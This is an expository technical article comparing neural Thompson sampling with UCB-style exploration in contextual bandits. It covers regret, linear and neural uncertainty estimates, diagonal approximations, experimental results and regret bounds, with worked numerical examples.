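# Neural Thompson sampling for contextual bandits, and what posterior sampling costs compared with deterministic upper bounds

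## Contextual bandits and two ways to explore

A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which an algorithm repeatedly receives a description of each available option, chooses one, and observes only that option's outcome. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines can find out which pays best only by playing them. The same problem arises when a website selects a news story or advertisement for a visitor.

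To choose well, the algorithm needs a reward model, a function that predicts an option's average payoff from its description. The classic reward model is linear. A neural network can represent far more complicated relationships, but the uncertainty in its predictions is much harder to estimate. An algorithm that ignores this uncertainty can permanently settle on the wrong option. Two families of methods use the uncertainty to explore. Thompson sampling randomly draws one reward model from those that are plausible given the data, and acts as if it were true. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods use no randomness, and add a bonus to each prediction that grows with its uncertainty.

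### Rounds, rewards and regret

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treat choosing articles for Yahoo's front page as a contextual bandit problem. In each round, the algorithm observes a set of arms, each with a feature vector x, called its context. Here an arm is an article, and the vector combines facts about the article and the visitor. The algorithm shows one article and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, but it doesn't learn whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. It adds the features and the reward to its data, and the next round has a new visitor and perhaps a different pool of articles.

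Similar visitors and similar articles have similar feature vectors, so one click can inform many later predictions. Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on a record of more than 33 million Yahoo events, where it received 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that didn't use context.

Regret is the usual measure of performance. Write μₜ* for the expected reward of the best arm in round t and μₜ for that of the arm the algorithm chose. Over T rounds,

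R(T) = Σₜ (μₜ* − μₜ).

If the best article has a 6% chance of a click and the algorithm shows one with a 5% chance, regret grows by 0.01, whether or not the visitor clicks. If regret grows in proportion to T, the algorithm keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. If it grows more slowly, such as in proportion to √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Why the best prediction is not enough

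The greedy algorithm fits the reward model and always chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward. It corrects overestimates, because it keeps choosing the overestimated arm and the lower-than-predicted rewards bring the estimate down. But if it underestimates an arm and stops choosing it, it gets no new data from that arm to correct the estimate.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that pay out with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If it tries the worst arm first and wins twice, that arm's estimate rises, later settles near 0.7, and stays above the 0.5 estimates for the two arms it has never tried.

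Such accidents matter even when they are rare. In a small example in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the greedy algorithm has no regret after its first pulls with probability 0.81, and misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01. Even a 1% chance of missing it makes average regret grow linearly, because regret keeps accumulating in those runs.

The greedy algorithm can work well when contexts vary enough. Different arms then look best for different visitors, so the algorithm collects varied data without deliberate exploration. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that with two arms, linear rewards and sufficiently diverse contexts, greedy regret grows only as log T, the best possible rate. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains more generally when greedy fails. It can get stuck on a "decoy", a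 false reward model that correctly predicts the reward of the arm it ranks best, although another arm has a higher true reward. Playing the decoy's top-ranked arm never produces evidence against the decoy. For linear contextual bandits, whether greedy fails depends on how diverse the contexts are. But when the rewards can be any function that does not change too abruptly, greedy fails on almost every instance. People use neural networks because they are flexible, so the positive result for linear models is probably little reassurance for neural ones.

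One remedy that takes little computation is ε-greedy, which chooses a random arm with a small probability ε and the greedy arm otherwise. Its random choices ignore what has been learned about each arm. Russo and colleagues consider one arm with 600 successes in 1,000 trials, another with 400 in 1,000, and a third with 2 in 5. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, yet ε-greedy tries it as often as the third, about which very little is known. Thompson sampling would choose the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

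### Two rules on a linear model

Suppose that an arm's expected reward is xᵀθ, the sum of its features weighted by an unknown parameter vector θ. After some rounds the algorithm has a record of chosen feature vectors xₛ and rewards rₛ. Both rules begin with the same two quantities,

V = λI + Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ and b = Σₛ rₛxₛ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small positive constant. The ridge estimate θ̂ = V⁻¹b is the parameter vector that minimises squared error plus a penalty of λ times its squared length. The matrix V counts how much the algorithm has explored each direction in feature space. Every choice adds to it, so its inverse shrinks along the directions that the algorithm has tried and stays large along the others. Up to a scale factor, V⁻¹ is the covariance matrix of θ: it records how uncertain each parameter is and how the errors move together.

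For an arm with features x, the prediction is xᵀθ̂ and the uncertainty is s(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x). LinUCB, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, chooses the arm with the highest score

xᵀθ̂ + α·s(x).

Li and colleagues fit separate coefficients for each article, but the formula is the same when all arms share one θ. The multiplier α sets the size of the bonus. If rewards are independent given the contexts and α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), the true mean lies within α·s(x) of the prediction with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, α is about 2.4. Li and colleagues warn that this value can be larger than necessary and a tuned one may get more clicks.

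LinTS, the linear form of Thompson sampling, draws a parameter vector θ̃ from the normal distribution N(θ̂, α²V⁻¹) and chooses the arm with the highest xᵀθ̃. This distribution comes from the penalised squared error, which equals (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) plus a constant. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is therefore exactly Gaussian, with mean θ̂ and covariance proportional to V⁻¹. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, gave the first regret guarantee for LinTS. The guarantee holds even when rewards are not Gaussian, but it requires sampling from a wider distribution than the posterior, and its bound is worse than the best UCB bounds by a factor of √d, where d is the number of features.

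Under LinTS, the sampled reward of an arm is a normal variable with mean xᵀθ̂ and standard deviation α·s(x). The LinUCB bonus is the same α·s(x). *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) presents the two rules side by side in this notation, and they are nearly identical until the last step.

Thompson sampling is the much older of the two methods. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, dealt with comparing treatments on small samples. Researchers largely neglected the method until around 2011, when Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, tested it on real advertisements with simulated clicks. Their best version had a regret of 3.72%, compared with 4.14% for the best LinUCB setting, 5.00% for the greedy algorithm and 31.95% for random choice. The greedy algorithm did fairly well, and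 Chapelle and Li suspected that this was partly because the changing contexts led it to explore.

### A worked example

Suppose two arms have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 1. The algorithm has chosen the first arm three times, for an average reward of 0.6, and the second arm once, for a reward of 0.5. Then V is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 4 and 2, and b = (1.8, 0.5). The ridge estimates are 1.8/4 = 0.45 and 0.5/2 = 0.25. The penalty lowers both estimates below the observed averages, and it lowers the second more because that arm has less data.

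The uncertainties are 1/√4 = 0.50 and 1/√2 = 0.71. With α = 0.5, the bonuses are 0.25 and 0.35, and the LinUCB scores are 0.70 and 0.60. LinUCB chooses the first arm and would do so whenever these scores recurred.

LinTS with the same α draws a reward for the first arm from a normal distribution with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.25, and for the second from one with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.35. The two draws are independent here because V is diagonal. Their difference has mean 0.20 and standard deviation √(0.0625 + 0.125) = 0.43. LinTS picks the second arm when its draw is larger, which happens with probability Φ(−0.20/0.43) ≈ 0.32, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

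Suppose the first arm is chosen once more and gives zero reward. Its entry in V rises to 5, its estimate drops to 0.36, and its LinUCB score drops to 0.58, below the second arm's 0.60. LinUCB then switches to the second arm with certainty, while the probability that Thompson sampling chooses that arm rises only from 32% to about 40%.

LinUCB's choice also depends on the multiplier α. If α had been 1 in the original situation, the scores would have been 0.95 and 0.96, and LinUCB would have chosen the second arm. The corresponding Thompson sampling probability is 41%. A small change in settings or data can switch the choice of a deterministic rule, while the probabilities of a random rule shift gradually. This difference also affects how well the two rules work with delayed feedback.

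### From linear models to neural networks

The linear case is easy because the squared error is quadratic in θ, and a quadratic in the exponent gives a Gaussian. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so its squared error is generally not quadratic in them. For example, a toy network with one hidden unit has output w₂·max(0, w₁x). Doubling w₁ from 0.5 to 1 and halving w₂ from 0.8 to 0.4 leaves the output the same for every x, so no amount of data can distinguish the two settings. The weights that fit equally well lie along a curve, and a Gaussian cannot take that shape. Computing the exact posterior would require integrating over all the weights at once, which is infeasible for a network of any useful size. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, call an exact posterior intractable for all but the simplest models.

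The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over the network's weights with a Gaussian centered on the best-fitting weights θ̂, which are found by training. Its covariance matrix is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, at θ̂. The Gaussian is therefore narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights there, and wide where the loss is flat. For the linear model, the approximation is exact.

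For a neural network, a Gaussian posterior with the inverse Hessian as its covariance is only an approximation, and it is hard to compute because a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) also points out that training usually ends at a saddle point, where the loss still curves downward in some directions, so the inverse Hessian is not a valid covariance matrix.

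The common way out is to replace the network near θ̂ with a straight-line approximation,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ̂).

Here g(x) is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights. It measures how much the prediction for this arm would change if each weight changed slightly. In the toy network at x = 1, g = (0.8, 0.5), so the output responds more to w₁ than to w₂. Once θ̂ is fixed, the approximation is linear in the weights, with g(x) in place of x. The linear methods therefore extend to networks by building V from these gradient features, computing an uncertainty √(g(x)ᵀV⁻¹g(x)) for each arm, and then either adding a bonus or drawing a sample.

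Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, show that a popular shortcut for the Hessian, which keeps only products of first derivatives, amounts to linearising the network. The shortcut also guarantees that no direction has negative curvature. Their results matter for Thompson sampling because weights drawn from the resulting Gaussian give some wildly wrong predictions in the original network. This happens because the Gaussian covers regions where the true posterior has little mass. The same weights give sensible predictions in the linearised network. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) still lists severe underfitting as a known fault of the plain Laplace approximation.

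Linearisation also introduces errors. In the toy network, moving to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.4 leaves the true output at 0.4, but the linear approximation gives 0.6. How much these errors matter depends on how far the posterior spreads from θ̂. In *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) argue that a Gaussian approximation has a fixed error that more computation cannot remove, and they propose sampling directly from the network's posterior.

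### Two kinds of cost

The computation a method needs per round and the regret it incurs need not rise together. In the worked example, LinUCB and LinTS need similar amounts of computation. Both need V⁻¹, after which LinUCB evaluates a bonus for each arm and LinTS draws two random numbers. Sampling can even require less computation. Agrawal and Goyal point out that when the arms form a continuous set, finding the highest upper confidence bound can be NP-hard, whereas sampling θ̃ leaves only a linear function to maximise. With a short list of arms this advantage disappears, and for large networks the uncertainty estimate takes most of the computation.

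The random draw in Thompson sampling can itself add regret. If the estimates in the worked example are exactly right, LinUCB has no regret in that round, while Thompson sampling loses 0.20 with probability 0.32, or 0.064 on average. If the second arm is actually better by 0.20, LinUCB loses the full 0.20 and Thompson sampling loses about 0.136 on average. Within a single round, then, the draw lowers expected regret only if the estimates are more likely than not to have the arms in the wrong order. The benefit comes in later rounds, from the extra data. One more trial of the second arm cuts that arm's standard deviation from 0.35 to 0.29.

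## NeuralTS and NeuralUCB: the same uncertainty estimate, with and without a draw

*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) introduced NeuralUCB, which applies LinUCB to gradient features. The same researchers and Weitong Zhang published NeuralTS, the Thompson sampling counterpart, in 2021. The two algorithms train the same network on the same loss and keep the same record of what they have explored. NeuralUCB adds a bonus to each prediction, while NeuralTS replaces each prediction with a random draw around it.

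### The network and its loss

The reward model is a fully connected network with L layers and m units in each hidden layer,

f(x; θ) = √m · W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W₁x))),

where φ(z) = max(0, z) and W₁ to W_L are matrices of weights. The vector θ lists all p weights. A network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units has 20 × 20 + 20 = 420 of them.

The starting weights θ₀ are random, but each hidden layer consists of two identical halves, and the output layer gives them opposite signs. If the second half of the feature vector also repeats the first, the two halves of the network cancel and it predicts exactly zero for every arm. LinUCB also predicts zero before any data arrive, since its ridge estimate starts at zero.

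After each round, gradient descent starts again from θ₀ and approximately minimises

½ Σₛ (f(xₛ; θ) − rₛ)² + ½ mλ‖θ − θ₀‖²

over all the arms chosen so far and their rewards. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty for moving away from θ₀, and it does the work of the ridge penalty: with little data the weights stay near θ₀ and the predictions near zero. It also keeps the weights in a region where the straight-line approximation of the network is reasonable. Retraining on the full history every round is slow, so in practice people do it less often. Zhou and colleagues retrained every 50 or 100 rounds in their experiments.

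### From gradients to a standard deviation

Write g_k for the gradient features of arm k. The matrix U, which has p rows and p columns, takes the place of V in the linear case. It starts as λI. In each round, NeuralTS computes a variance for every arm,

σ_k² = λ · g_kᵀU⁻¹g_k / m,

and after playing arm a it adds g_a g_aᵀ/m to U.

Dividing by m compensates for gradients getting longer as the network gets wider, roughly in proportion to √m. The factor λ cancels the one in the starting matrix, so the initial variance is ‖g_k‖²/m for any λ. Suppose this initial variance and λ are both 1. If the algorithm plays the arm n times and the arm's gradient stays the same, the variance drops to 1/(1 + n), which is 0.5 after one trial and 0.1 after nine. The variance also drops for other arms with similar gradients.

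In the linear case an arm's features are fixed, but gradient features change whenever the network trains. U adds up gradients from different stages of training, and neither algorithm recomputes the old ones. The record of what has been explored is therefore slightly out of date, and more so if the network's weights have changed a lot.

### A bonus or a draw

NeuralTS draws a reward for each arm from a normal distribution,

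r̃_k ~ N(f(x_k; θ), ν²σ_k²),

and plays the arm with the highest draw. The constant ν sets how much it explores. NeuralUCB plays the arm with the highest score

f(x_k; θ) + γ√(g_kᵀU⁻¹g_k / m).

The NeuralUCB formula lacks the factor λ, but the multiplier γ can include it. When γ = ν√λ, the NeuralUCB bonus equals one standard deviation of the distribution from which NeuralTS draws.

| Step | NeuralUCB | NeuralTS |
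|---|---|---|
| Reward model and loss | network f, squared error plus penalty | the same |
| Uncertainty matrix | λI, plus ggᵀ/m for each arm played | the same |
| Gradients added to the matrix | from the weights before retraining | from the weights after retraining |
| Score of arm k | f_k + γ√(g_kᵀU⁻¹g_k / m) | one draw from N(f_k, ν²λ·g_kᵀU⁻¹g_k / m) |
| Choice | highest score | highest score |

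The timing of the gradients makes little difference, so the only real difference between the two algorithms is how they score actions. The documentation of Calvera, a library of neural bandit algorithms, gives them the same interface and the same formula for updating the matrix, but separate scoring formulas. Comparing them with Calvera's default settings would mostly measure the effect of their training schedules, because after an initial period NeuralTS retrains once it has 64 new observations, while NeuralUCB waits for 1,024.

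Zhou and colleagues derive a γ that changes each round, and their regret theorem relies on it. But the formula contains constants that are unknown in practice, and in their synthetic experiments they used a fixed γ, chosen as the best of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Both γ and ν therefore have to be tuned when the algorithms are used.

Suppose two arms have predicted rewards of 0.60 and 0.55 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15. With a bonus of one standard deviation, NeuralUCB scores them 0.65 and 0.70 and plays the second. With a bonus of less than half a standard deviation, it would play the first. For NeuralTS, the difference between the two draws (first minus second) has mean 0.05 and standard deviation √(0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.158, so NeuralTS plays the second arm with probability Φ(−0.05/0.158), or 38%.

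LinTS draws parameters, but NeuralTS keeps its trained network weights and draws one number per arm. This avoids the problem that Immer and colleagues found, where weights drawn from a Gaussian give wild predictions in the original network. The draw also adds almost no computation. With K arms, NeuralTS computes K gradients and K values of gᵀU⁻¹g, exactly as NeuralUCB does, and then draws K random numbers.

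NeuralTS lacks one computational advantage that Thompson sampling can have. *Spectral Thompson sampling* (2026) deals with a linear model in which the algorithm draws a single parameter vector and then computes only a weighted sum for each arm, whereas the corresponding UCB algorithm must compute a confidence bound for each arm. NeuralTS must compute every arm's standard deviation before it can draw. Drawing a whole vector of weights from the Gaussian would avoid this, but it would require factorising a p × p matrix, which takes far more computation when the network is large and the list of arms is short.

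### What independent draws ignore

The network probably makes similar errors on arms with similar gradients, such as underestimating both. Under the linearised model, the covariance between the rewards of arms i and j is ν²λ·g_iᵀU⁻¹g_j/m. NeuralTS uses this expression only for i = j and draws each arm's reward independently.

In the example, suppose the errors of the two arms have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the difference is then 0.05² + 0.15² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0115, so its standard deviation is 0.107, and the second arm wins 32% of joint draws, compared with 38% of independent ones. The change is small because most of the second arm's uncertainty is its own. If both standard deviations were 0.15, the second arm would win 41% of independent draws but only 23% of joint ones.

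The effect can be much larger with many similar arms. Suppose one arm has a known reward of 0.60, and ten near-copies of another arm each have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. In joint draws, the ten copies get nearly the same value, so the probability that any of them exceeds 0.60 is about 16%. In independent draws, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. NeuralUCB does not have this problem, because the highest score among ten copies of an arm is the same as the score of one. The extra exploration should not last long, because trying any copy reduces the uncertainty about all ten, but a website with hundreds of similar articles could lose some clicks.

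*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) explains why joint predictions matter in general. In one example, a service must recommend two of four films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. The first film suits only one type, the second suits only the other, and the third and fourth are moderately popular with both. Individually, the first two films each have a 50% chance of pleasing the user, and the last two each have a 62% chance. But recommending the last two leaves a more than 10% chance that the user likes neither, while the first two are almost certain to include one the user likes. Joint predictions therefore matter for algorithms that choose several arms at once. Calvera has a setting for this, in which NeuralTS still draws separately for each arm.

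A different example, in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), shows how an agent can fail when it doesn't distinguish noise in the rewards from uncertainty about their mean. NeuralTS makes this distinction with σ_k, so the example isn't an objection to it. All arms but one are known to pay out half the time. The last arm either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. An agent that only predicts the next reward of each arm can't tell the arms apart, and its regret grows with the number of arms, while exact Thompson sampling has constant regret. With accurate estimates, NeuralTS would have a standard deviation near zero for the known arms and a large one for the last arm, and it would try the last arm within a couple of rounds on average.

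Joint draws would not be hard to add. Once the algorithm has U⁻¹g_k for every arm, it can fill in a K × K covariance matrix, which is tiny for 20 arms, and draw all K rewards from it together. In *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling*, Dai, Shu and colleagues (2022) instead draw a whole reward function at once by training a network from random starting weights with a random function added to its output. Similar arms then get similar draws automatically.

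Whether joint draws would reduce regret in practice is less clear. The best evidence comes from RandUCB, which multiplies the UCB bonus by a random number. In its standard form, all arms share one random number per round. If that number were standard normal, the second arm in the two-arm example would win 31% of the time, the same as if the errors were perfectly correlated. In a variant, each arm gets its own number, as in NeuralTS. *Old Dog Learns New Tricks* (2019), which introduced RandUCB, found that the variant did no better. Its experiments did not involve neural networks, but they suggest that the K separate draws of NeuralTS bring no benefit over a single one.

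### Keeping only the diagonal

The full matrix U is too large to use with most networks. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Zhou and colleagues used a network with 7,840 inputs and a hidden layer of 100 units. It has 784,100 weights, so U would have over 600 billion entries and take up about 2.5 terabytes at four bytes each. In practice, both algorithms therefore keep only the diagonal of U, which has one number per weight. On MNIST the diagonal takes up about three megabytes, and inverting it only requires taking the reciprocal of each entry.

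The entries off the diagonal record which combinations of weights the data have constrained. Suppose that there are only two weights, that λ = 1, and that the algorithm has played an arm with gradient features (1, 1) nine times. Leaving out the division by m,

U = [10 9; 9 10],

where the semicolon separates the rows. For the arm it has played, gᵀU⁻¹g = 2/19 and the standard deviation is 0.32. For an untried arm with features (1, −1), gᵀU⁻¹g = 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41, the same as before any data. Nine trials have fixed the sum of the two weights but not their difference. With only the diagonal, both arms have a standard deviation of √(2/10) = 0.45. The approximation makes the well-tested arm look more uncertain than it is and the untried arm far less so, and the algorithm loses its reason to explore.

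In a large network, the diagonal can also keep the uncertainty from shrinking much. Suppose ‖g‖²/m = 1 and the gradient is spread evenly over 7,460 weights, with λ = 1 again. After 100 trials of the arm, the full matrix gives a standard deviation of 0.10, while the diagonal gives 0.99 because each trial adds only 1/7,460 to each entry. The error will usually be smaller in practice, since real gradients are less even and people often use a much smaller λ. A lower ν or γ also offsets some of the error, but it shrinks every arm's uncertainty by the same factor, so it can't restore the differences between arms.

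In *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared both algorithms using the full matrix and using only its diagonal. They chose a network small enough for the full matrix, which had 7,460 rows and columns. On two synthetic problems with 20 arms per round, the diagonal versions had significantly more regret. On real data, the diagonal did little harm on Shuttle, a set of space shuttle sensor readings, but the full matrix did much better on Mushroom, where the task is to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Jia and colleagues point out that the damage depends on how correlated the gradient features are, which nobody can know in advance. They also note that the regret guarantees of NeuralUCB and NeuralTS assume the full matrix, so they don't cover the diagonal versions.

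Jia and colleagues were promoting their own algorithm, which needs no such matrix, but they compared the full and diagonal versions directly, and I see no reason for that test to favour either version. Dai and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They used both algorithms to choose settings for other machine learning models, got poor results, and attributed them to the diagonal approximation. They didn't run the full matrix, so the cause could be something else.

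### The first experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tested synthetic problems with 20 features, four arms and 10,000 rounds, using a network with 420 weights. The reward was one of three nonlinear functions of the features, such as the cosine of a weighted sum, plus noise. They then turned four classification datasets into bandit problems of 15,000 rounds each: Covertype (forest cover types), Magic (telescope signals), Statlog (another version of the shuttle data) and MNIST. Each class becomes an arm, and choosing the correct class gives a regret of 0, while any other class gives 1. To distinguish the arms, they put the example's features in the kth block of the feature vector for arm k and zeros elsewhere, so the 784 pixels of an MNIST image become 7,840 inputs.

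NeuralUCB had substantially less regret than LinUCB, which failed on nearly all the problems because it can only fit linear functions. An ε-greedy algorithm with the same network had regret between the two, so the network accounted for part of the improvement and the exploration bonus for the rest. A simpler version of NeuralUCB, which fits a linear model to the gradient features of the network at its random starting weights, also did worse than the full version. Those features are evidently not good enough without training the network.

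The closest competitor was a set of ten networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data. In each round the algorithm picks one network at random and follows its predictions. This roughly approximates Thompson sampling, using the ten networks in place of the posterior. On some datasets it performed nearly as well as NeuralUCB.

Zhang and colleagues tested NeuralTS on six classification datasets: MNIST, Adult (census records), Covertype, Magic, Mushroom and Shuttle. They compared it with NeuralUCB, bootstrapped networks, ε-greedy, and linear and kernel versions of both UCB and Thompson sampling. NeuralTS and NeuralUCB were the most competitive methods overall, and neither was clearly better on every dataset, which is unsurprising given how much they have in common.

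When Zhang and colleagues delayed the rewards and released them in batches, the regret of NeuralTS rose much less than that of NeuralUCB as the batches grew. The two-arm example shows why. If the same pair of arms comes up 100 times before any reward arrives, NeuralUCB with a bonus of one standard deviation plays the second arm all 100 times. NeuralTS plays it about 38 times and the first arm about 62 times, so it learns about both. Advertising systems often get their feedback in batches, so this may be the best practical reason to prefer the random draw.

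These early comparisons made tuning easier than it is in real use. Zhou and colleagues tried several values for each algorithm's settings and reported the best. A company running a bandit on real visitors can't rerun the same month with a different γ, and its regret would include the losses from any bad settings it tried. Jia and colleagues instead tuned on the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, which is somewhat closer to real use. They again found that the neural algorithms had much less regret than the linear ones on Mushroom and Shuttle. But a neural network only helps if the rewards are nonlinear enough, and the improvement on Adult was limited.

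### What the uncertainty costs in time

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, NeuralTS and NeuralUCB both took two to three times as long as ε-greedy, and bootstrapped networks often took more than five times as long. ε-greedy trains the same kind of network but doesn't estimate uncertainty. If training time was about the same for all three, the uncertainty estimate took between half and two thirds of the running time of NeuralTS and NeuralUCB, even with a diagonal approximation of the matrix. NeuralTS's random draw can't be a noticeable part of that, because on MNIST it takes only ten random numbers per round, while each of the ten standard deviations requires a sum over hundreds of thousands of weights. The bootstrapped method has no uncertainty matrix, but it trains ten networks instead of one.

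Jia and colleagues measured training time and arm-selection time separately. Training took about the same time for all the neural algorithms, but NeuralTS and NeuralUCB took much longer to select an arm. With the full matrix, selection time rose steeply as the network grew, and using the diagonal cut it significantly. Selection time also rose with the number of arms, because each arm needs its own gradient and standard deviation. When they doubled the width of the hidden layers from 64 to 128 units, the full matrix no longer fit in their graphics cards' memory, so they could run only the diagonal versions.

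## What sampling costs in regret

Regret theorems give an upper limit on how fast losses add up over many rounds. They usually state it as an order of growth, such as d√T for d features and T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. For linear models, the limit is higher for Thompson sampling than for UCB. The limits for NeuralTS and NeuralUCB have the same order, but both theorems depend on conditions that real networks don't meet.

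### The extra √d in linear models

When rewards are linear and there may be infinitely many arms, the best UCB algorithms have regret of order d√T for any true parameter vector θ, and no algorithm can improve on this order in general. The guarantee for LinTS is of order d√(dT), which is ten times as large with 100 features. Both bounds are on frequentist regret, where θ is fixed and possibly unfavourable. LinTS does reach d√T in Bayesian regret, which averages over parameter vectors drawn from the prior that the algorithm uses.

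Both frequentist bounds multiply the size of the possible error by the total uncertainty of the chosen arms. The uncertainties s(x) add up to at most order √(dT), because each choice shrinks V⁻¹. A confidence interval that holds for any θ must extend about √d·s(x) on each side of the prediction. UCB loses at most about twice that in a round, so its total regret is at most roughly √d × √(dT) = d√T.

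The regret proofs for LinTS require a reasonable chance that the draw for the best arm is at least as high as its true reward. To ensure this, they multiply the posterior's standard deviation by about √d. A random vector with d coordinates is also about √d times as long as its typical extent in any one direction, and with unlimited arms, an arm may point in the same direction as the random error. The draw can then overestimate the chosen arm's reward by about d·s(x), which gives the extra √d in the regret bound.

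With n arms, only n directions matter, so the extra factor in the regret bound can be smaller when n is small. *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) gives a bound in which this factor is the square root of the smaller of 2d + 12 log T and 6 log(2nT). With 1,000 features, 10,000 rounds and 20 arms, the second term reduces the factor from 46 to 9. But specialised algorithms for finitely many arms reach √(dT), so the guarantee for LinTS is still worse than the best one by a factor of about √d.

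### How a wrong prior can trap LinTS

Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, show that the regret of LinTS without the wider distribution can grow linearly for a number of rounds exponential in d.

One of their examples has three fixed arms. With 300 features, each has a true weight of 1, and LinTS uses a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight. The first arm's reward is always zero. The second arm has the value −0.1 on the first 100 features and zero on the rest, so its average reward is −10. The third also has −0.1 on the first 100 features but 0.1 on the other 200, so its average reward is 10. LinTS starts with the second arm a quarter of the time. After a reward of about −10, its estimate for both the second and third arms is −5, because they share the first 100 features. The estimate for the third arm has a standard deviation of 1.6,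 so LinTS chooses that arm in only about one round in 1,300. Otherwise it nearly always picks the zero arm, which gives it no new information. With 1,200 features, the probability of choosing the third arm drops to about one in 8 billion. LinUCB would avoid this problem because it would try the third arm first, as the most uncertain at the start.

LinTS can also fail when rewards are less noisy than it assumes. In another example, the rewards have no noise, but LinTS assumes noise and shrinks its estimates towards zero. It tries every feature once and then retries one feature from each pair, usually the one that looks better. The retry raises that feature's estimate but leaves the other uncorrected, so the estimated sum for each pair is too high by 0.054 on average. LinTS must then choose repeatedly between zero reward and an arm that has the value −1/√d on every feature, where d is now the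 number of pairs. Together, the errors lower the arm's estimated reward by about 0.054√d, which is 0.54 with 100 pairs and 5.4 with 10,000. With 10,000 pairs, LinTS would typically choose the arm less than once in a million rounds even if its true reward were 1.4.

Hamidi and Bayati point out that UCB with its theoretical confidence width doesn't have these problems. In the second example, UCB avoids the problem because its bonus is large enough, growing with √d. LinUCB with a multiplier of 1 would typically never choose the better arm there.

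These failures occur only when there are many features and the arms make the errors add up. Hamidi and Bayati prove that LinTS needs hardly any widening if the best arm's direction varies enough and no direction is much more uncertain than the average. They simulated 50 features and 100 random arms per round, and widened the distribution fully only when the uncertainty was very uneven. The resulting regret was much closer to plain LinTS's than to the fully widened version's. The √d gap therefore comes mainly from guarding against bad cases. Feel-good Thompson sampling, which Anand and Liaw test, removes the gap in theory by favouring optimistic draws.

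### Effective dimension

Applying the linear bounds directly to gradient features would replace d with p, the number of weights. The MNIST network has 784,100 weights, so the bound would be far larger than any possible regret. The bounds for NeuralTS and NeuralUCB depend instead on the number of directions the contexts effectively occupy.

The neural tangent kernel matrix H compares every pair of contexts that appear during the run. With K arms and T rounds it has TK rows and columns. Each entry is approximately the inner product of two arms' gradient features at the random starting weights, divided by the width m, for a very wide network. With one hidden layer and contexts of length 1, the entry for two contexts at an angle φ is

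H(φ) = [sin φ + 1.5(π − φ) cos φ] / π.

The entry of H for a pair of contexts is 1.5 if they are identical, 0.78 if they are 60° apart and 0.32 if they are at right angles. For deeper networks, a recursion computes H one layer at a time.

The effective dimension is

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

The numerator of d̃ is the sum of log(1 + eigenvalue/λ) over the eigenvalues of H, so directions that barely appear in the contexts' gradient features add little. Suppose T = 10,000, K = 4 and λ = 1, and the gradient features are scaled to length 1. Then d̃ is about 1 if all 40,000 contexts have nearly the same gradient features, about 14 if the features are spread evenly over 20 directions, and about 2,600 if they are all at right angles to one another. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 10,000. Since √T is 100, a bound of d̃√T is useful only if d̃ is well below 100.

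### The NeuralTS theorem

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, assume that mean rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with scale R. All contexts have length 1, and every eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0, which holds if no two contexts are parallel. The network must also be wide enough and train for long enough. The theorem sets λ = 1 + 1/T and uses the exploration constant

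ν = B + R√(d̃ log(1 + TK/λ) + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)).

Here B is the larger of a small constant and √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), where h lists the true mean rewards of all contexts. B is large when the rewards vary in ways that the network finds hard to fit. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(T) ≤ C(1 + c_T) ν √(2λL(d̃ log(1 + TK) + 1)T) + smaller terms,

where C is a constant and c_T = √(4 log T + 2 log K). If B is no larger than order √d̃, then ν contributes √d̃ and the square root contributes √(d̃T), so the bound is of order d̃√T.

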